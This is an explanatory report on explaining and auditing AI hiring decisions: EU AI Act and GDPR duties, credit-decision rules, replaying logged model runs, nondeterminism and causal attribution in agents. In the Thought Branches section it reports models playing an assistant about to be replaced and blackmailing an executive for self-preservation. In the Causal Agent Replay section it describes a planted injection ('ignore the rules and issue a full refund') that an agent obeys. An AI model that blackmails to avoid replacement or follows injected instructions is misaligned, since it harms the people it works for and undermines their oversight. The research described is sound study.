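Keeping a record for ten years is hard to reconcile with privacy law when the record contains a CV. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need it for their stated purpose, and people can often demand its deletion. Exceptions include data needed to bring or defend a legal claim. The AI Act does not override these rules. Mahale acknowledges the conflict but does not try to resolve it.

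An applicant who has the company erase everything may also destroy the only evidence of why the tool rejected them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full record, with restricted access, until the deadline for legal claims has passed, and then delete the personal content. Before deleting it, the company could give the applicant a copy of the record, along with the random characters used in the hash. In a later dispute, the hash in the rejection letter would confirm that the copy was genuine.

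### What the AI Act requires of a log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mahale notes that the logs must help identify risks, monitor the system after its release, and help deployers monitor its operation. None of these purposes requires a log detailed enough to explain an individual decision. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Annex III lists employment as a high-risk area, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms, but the Act does not specify what a hiring tool's log must contain.

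The European Commission's request for technical standards does not fill this gap. It requires only that the standards cover all the elements in Article 12, so it relies on the same general wording. A draft standard on logging, which was open for comment until 20 August 2026, may be more specific, but its contents were not public.

None of these logging duties applies to hiring tools yet. The official text of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on EUR-Lex confirms Mahale's account of the delay. For systems listed in Annex III, it postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 19 and 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

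### The right to an explanation

Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its starting date remained 2 August 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the text, which covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. An affected person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

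*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. Mahale reads the article more narrowly. On that reading, a company could describe where the tool's output entered the procedure and what the decision was based on without establishing how the model reached "no".

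Mahale treats the right as already in force and points out that for about sixteen months people can demand explanations while nobody has to keep the logs that could support them. The starting date is clear, but the postponement may have left the right without practical effect until December 2027.

Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. An employer could therefore argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 identifies the systems by referring to Annex III, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too but did not.

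The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle for the applicant. It covers high-risk systems that are on the market or in use before the postponed rules start to apply. Apart from the Act's prohibitions and special provisions for public bodies and certain large EU databases, the Regulation applies to operators of these systems, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this exempts an employer that already uses a hiring tool from the whole Regulation, including Article 86. The applicant's best answer is that the recitals describe the provision as a grace period to give providers more time, which is a weak reason to deny people an explanation from a deployer. But the wording better supports the employer, and only a court can settle the question.

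If the company rejected the applicant in March 2026, Article 86 did not yet apply in any case. For later decisions, the exemption makes the record of the model version legally important, because that record may be the main evidence of whether and when the design changed.

### Rules that require the actual reasons

According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, Article 86 may have limited impact alongside the equivalent right in the GDPR, which already applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

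In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the GDPR entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. A complicated formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

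The September reply in the hiring case would not meet this standard. Without a record, the company could not say how a different work history would have changed the March result. The right mainly covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so the record of the recruiter's approval could determine whether the applicant can use that right.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle people who are refused credit to the specific main reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so a plausible reason is not enough. The debt-to-income reasons that Claude Sonnet 4 gave in the loan experiment left out religion, so a lender that copied them into its letters could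 be breaking the rule without knowing it.

Regulation B also requires lenders to keep the application and the information they used to evaluate it, generally for 25 months after notifying a consumer of the decision. This is more than four times the AI Act's minimum for logs. But the rule covers only credit, so it would not help the rejected job applicant, and it does not expressly require lenders to keep the model version or its settings.

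## Replaying a recorded decision to test an explanation

Suppose now that the company did keep a full record in March and that the supplier still has the weights. The company could then test the recruiter's September answer, "too little experience". It would run the March tool on the March prompt again, change one thing at a time, and see whether the tool still rejects the applicant:

1. Restore the recorded model version, configuration and prompt.
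2. Run the unchanged prompt many times to measure how much the output varies on its own.
3. Change only the factor that the explanation names, here the applicant's experience.
4. Run the edited prompt just as many times.
5. Do the same for rival factors, such as the employment gap, and compare the results.

### Restoring the system and editing the CV

A restored system can differ from the original without anyone noticing. To check for this, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, feed the recorded text to a trusted copy of the model, along with the original random seed, the number from which the software derives its random draws. They compare each recorded token with the one the copy would have chosen. When both sides ran the same model correctly, over 98% of the tokens matched. With 300 tokens of output, the check could reliably detect weights compressed to 4 bits. A one-word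 "no" is far too short for this, so the company would have to check saved reasoning text or other outputs from the same weeks.

Karvonen and colleagues also mention a bug in Anthropic's serving software that kept it from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. If a bug like that had caused the March rejection, a replay on repaired software would probably not reveal it.

The company also has to edit the CV carefully. Closing the employment gap by extending a job gives the applicant more experience too, so the test no longer separates the two explanations. Moving the earlier jobs closer to the later ones keeps total experience the same but makes the career start later. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark that includes simulated CV screening, handles such connections with a map of which attributes affect which others. In its data, gender affects the hiring label only through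 attributes such as education and work experience, so changing gender can change those as well. The company therefore has to decide whether to test the same CV with only the gap removed or the CV the applicant would have had without the gap, which would probably show more experience.

An irrelevant edit of similar length, like the control sentences in Rastogi's experiment, would show whether any change at all shifts the decision. The rival factors should also include features of the prompt. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, found that all four models tested picked the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when that résumé came second. When the stronger résumé came first, two of the models picked it less than half the time. If the March tool compared several applicants in one prompt, their order could have caused the decision.

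### The hiring case in numbers

Suppose the company runs three versions of the March prompt 100 times each, with these invented results:

| Version of the prompt | Rejections in 100 runs | 95% interval for the rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92 | 85 to 96% |
| More experience added | 88 | 80 to 93% |
| Employment gap removed | 31 | 23 to 41% |

The intervals show which underlying rates are compatible with each count. They come from Wilson's formula, where *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of runs and *z* is 1.96:

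interval = [*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The first row shows that the tool rejects this applicant about nine times in ten, so the March "no" is unlikely to have been just an unlucky draw. Removing the gap lowers the rejection rate by 61 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 49 to 70. Adding experience lowers it by only 4 points, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 13-point fall. The company would need roughly 900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 4-point effect.

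So "too little experience" is a poor explanation of this rejection, and the applicant was right to suspect the gap. But the test does not show that the tool ignored experience. If the job required ten years and the edit raised the applicant's total from seven to eight, the edit may have been too small to change the decision. The gap may also have been enough to cause the rejection on its own, which would hide any effect of experience.

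The company could check this by making both changes at once. If rejections then fell from 31 to 10, experience would matter once the gap was no longer a factor, and the reason given in the September reply would be real but secondary. The counts would still not show how the September model arrived at its reply.

If the model answers in one word and the supplier reveals the token probabilities, the company needs only one run of each version, because it can read the probability of "no" directly. The company needs repeated runs if the supplier hides the probabilities or if the model writes reasoning text first, since the reasoning may differ each time.

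The applicant may also ask whether that one March run would still have ended in rejection without the gap. Frequencies can again only bound the answer, as Tian and Pearl show in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013). Without the gap, between 61 (92 − 31) and 69 (100 − 31) of the 92 rejections would not have occurred. The probability that the gap was necessary for the March rejection is therefore between 66% (61/92) and 75% (69/92), before allowing for error in the counts.

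### Testing a sentence in the reasoning text

If the company saved the model's reasoning text, it can also test whether a stated reason influenced the rest of the run. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) cut off reasoning text just before a given sentence, let the model continue from there 100 times, and compared the outcomes of continuations that made that sentence's point with the outcomes of those that didn't.

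Macar and colleagues had four open models play a company's AI assistant that was about to be replaced and had access to an executive's compromising emails. They chose runs that ended in blackmail. Some contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like the motive. The researchers deleted these sentences and, because models often repeat a deleted point later, kept rerunning the models until the point no longer appeared. Removing the statements about survival hardly changed the models' behavior, while removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The researchers do not take this as proof that self-preservation played no part, because their method only examines text.

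They also had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The CV stayed the same, but the name changed to suggest different genders and ethnicities. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified pushed the model strongly towards "no". When a name suggesting a Black woman was compared with one suggesting a White man, differences in which points the model raised accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision across eight prompts.

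A stated reason can therefore influence a decision and still result from something the text never mentions. If the March reasoning had discussed only experience, deleting that discussion might have changed the "no", even though the gap had led the model to bring up experience.

### Why exact repetition fails

Running each version once with the temperature set to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, would test a different configuration if the March tool used a higher temperature. It would also hide a fall in the probability of "no" from 92% to 60%, because "no" would still be the more likely word.

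Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same text each time either. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

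The differences come from rounding, which makes a total depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in many random orders and got 102 different totals.

The order of the calculations changes because the server adapts its kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, to the size of the batch, and nobody can recreate that batch from the company's log. A common explanation is that the chip's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this was not the problem, since repeating the same large multiplication 1,000 times gave results identical to the last bit.

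In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a standard server. The text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's solutions changed for 790 of 1,319 mathematics problems, but its final answer changed for only 33. The consequences can be greater for agents. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) report that changing the layout of the batch led to a different tool call for 2 of 188 requests.

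### Ways to make runs repeatable

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines used them, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels were also slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the ordinary server, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

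With this method, one request that needs a repeatable answer slows down every other request in its batch. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured 931 tokens per second from a server handling 11 requests at once. When one of those requests needed a repeatable answer, the server's built-in deterministic mode cut throughput to 415 tokens per second.

In their alternative, the server generates tokens the fast way and then rechecks them in fixed-size groups, which keeps the order of additions the same. If a token does not match, the server discards everything from that point and continues from the corrected token. Only requests that need repeatability go through the check, so the same server produced 911 tokens per second.

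BlockLock keeps the size and layout of the batch constant for the protected request and fills any unused space with padding. Other users' requests can then change without affecting the protected request's arithmetic. On vLLM, a widely used serving program, this added 5.4% to 6.9% to response time, while vLLM's own batch-invariant mode more than doubled it. BlockLock's guarantee holds only for one combination of hardware, software and batch size.

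Detent, from November 2026, keeps the fast kernels but fixes the values that the server uses to choose between them. Each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long to generate as on a standard server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. With recorded seeds, all 512 test answers from each of three models replayed bit for bit in different batches, even at a temperature of 1.

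*Vosti* (2026), a formal treatment of the problem, adds that reliable kernels are not enough if the scheduler or the cache gives them different input. The supplier must also have been using one of these methods in March. Otherwise, turning one on in September gives a result the company can repeat, but it may not be the result from March.

### When comparing rates is enough

The company can test "too little experience" without reproducing the March run exactly. It only needs to know whether an edit changes how often the tool rejects the applicant, and rounding affects the edited and unedited runs alike. Mahale adds that nobody should report an effect smaller than the variation between unchanged replays. All versions should run on the same hardware and software, preferably in alternation, so that a busy hour on the server does not affect only one version.

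Exact repetition matters more when someone questions whether the logged output is genuine. Either "yes" or "no" would pass a comparison of rates as a possible output of the March model. Karvonen and colleagues note that with the original seed, a provider has almost no room to substitute another output.

It also helps determine what would have happened in March without the gap. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the company can recover the March random numbers from the log, it can reuse them with the edited CV. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which token A has a probability of 0.6, B has 0.4, and the software draws A. If an edit raises A to 0.7, the same random numbers must produce A again. In the hiring case, "no" falls from 0.92 to 0.31, so the answer may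 change, and one replay shows whether it does.

Without the recorded numbers, the company can only consider those that would have produced "no" in March. For a choice between two words, these produce "no" again without the gap in 31/92 of cases (34%), slightly more than the 31% from fresh draws. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this method always favours the token the software originally drew.

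### Finding the decisive step in an agent's run

An agent that screens applicants might search a database, read a reference, score the CV and send a letter. Rerunning the whole task to test an edit takes a lot of computation, and the runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the edit. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) avoids part of this problem in tests of search agents. It keeps the recorded steps up to one search, deletes one of the ten documents returned, and lets the agent continue from there.

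*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses a similar method to find which step caused a bad outcome. In one example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The log shows which step paid out the money, but the agent made the decision one step earlier. Having another model read the log to find the deciding step is unreliable, since the best such method identified the right step only about 14% of the time on a standard benchmark.

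Causal Agent Replay keeps everything before a given step unchanged, has the model decide that step again, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times for each step and counts the bad outcomes. However, an irrelevant early step can appear important, because the model also decides every later step again, including the decisive one.

Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step at which restarting the run still changes the outcome by more than chance could explain. In an invented example, if restarting at either the lookup or the decision leads to a refund in 40% of runs, and restarting at either the payment or the confirmation always leads to one, then the decision is the point of commitment.

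Some failures require two mistakes, so neither step is solely responsible. For these, Shah uses the Shapley value, which is the average amount a step adds to the risk of failure across different combinations of the other steps. In an artificial run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, the method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step about zero. The three scores totaled 0.909, close to the exact value of 0.91. Shah validated the method only on small artificial examples like this one, where the right answer was known.

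### When a step with no influence looks decisive

Mahale uses a made-up chain of four steps to show how misleading the size of an effect can be. Each of the first three steps produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 2 is a retrieval, and steps 1 and 3 influence nothing. Step 4 copies step 2's result nine times out of ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4. In the recorded run, both produced 1, so the outcome was 1.

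| Step | Role | Average change if later steps decide afresh | Average change if later randomness stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No influence | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | No influence | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | Carries out the result | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When an investigator reruns step 1 and all the steps after it, step 2 produces 0 half the time. The average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, the same drop as when the investigator reruns step 2 itself. Step 1 therefore gets the same score as the decisive step. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the chain, so more repetitions would not distinguish them.

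To fix this, the investigator gives each later step the same random number it had in the recorded run. If the investigator reruns step 1, step 2 produces 1 again and the outcome does not change. Rerunning step 2 still changes the outcome, so the investigator can tell that step 2 was decisive.

This fix fails in about one run in ten, when step 4 originally reversed the result. With the randomness fixed, step 4 reverses whatever step 2 produces, so one of them is always 1 and the other 0. The outcome stays at 0.5, and the decisive step appears to have no effect. If the investigator instead holds step 4 at its recorded result, rerunning step 2 changes the average outcome by 0.25. The effects cancel exactly only because steps 2 and 4 count equally. A score of zero therefore doesn't prove that a step did nothing, and the log must include the original randomness so that an investigator can recognise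 such cases.

A step can also score zero because it produces the same result every time. A retrieval that always returns the same wrong job history would look harmless however much damage it did. To detect the damage, the investigator would have to replace the result deliberately.

Mahale also applied Shah's rule to 60 runs of the chain. The rule selected step 4 every time, but step 2 had the largest effect under fixed randomness in 52 of the runs. Mahale does not call either result wrong. Shah's rule finds where the outcome became settled, and the other measure finds the step whose own result made the difference. An applicant who believes the agent retrieved the wrong job history needs the second measure.

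Keeping randomness fixed is harder in a real language model. One common method divides the range from 0 to 1 into a segment for each token, sized by its probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a random number. If an edit changes one probability, all the later boundaries move, and the same random number can select an unrelated token. In simulations where an edit moved 18% of the probability to other tokens, this method kept the original token as little as 0.44% of the time with a vocabulary of 100,000. A better method kept it 82% of the time, but it needs the original probabilities as well as the random numbers. Mahale has not tested either method on a language model.

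### What replay leaves open

Even a perfect replay shows only which inputs changed the output, not how the model used them. The model may have counted the gap against the applicant directly or treated it as a sign that the applicant's skills were out of date. Either could produce 92 rejections with the gap and 31 without it. Similarly, no one could tell from Claude 3.5 Haiku's correct sums that it had reached them by a different method from the one it described.

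If the company has the weights and input needed for the replay, researchers can also recompute the model's activations and use interpretability tools to trace or alter them. The findings may still depend on the researcher's choices. In a companion study, Mahale compared pairs of defensible methods for analysing a model's internal circuits and found that in 73.2% of the pairs, the two methods led to different conclusions.

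Unnatural edits can make a real influence look weak. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences into models' reasoning text to discourage blackmail, the effect was usually close to zero, and the models often ignored or soon overrode the new text. Sentences with the same meaning that the models had generated themselves at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. If the new job in an edited CV is implausible, the model might discount it and make the same decision, and the company could wrongly conclude that experience does not matter.

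Replaying an agent's decision could also repeat what its tools did, such as sending a rejection letter. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, and Mahale would have the replay software refuse to run dangerous tools and record each refusal. The software can return logged results instead of running a tool, but only for requests the agent made in the original run. If the edited CV leads the agent to contact a former employer it did not contact in March, the log contains no reply, and the investigator has to invent one or stop the run.
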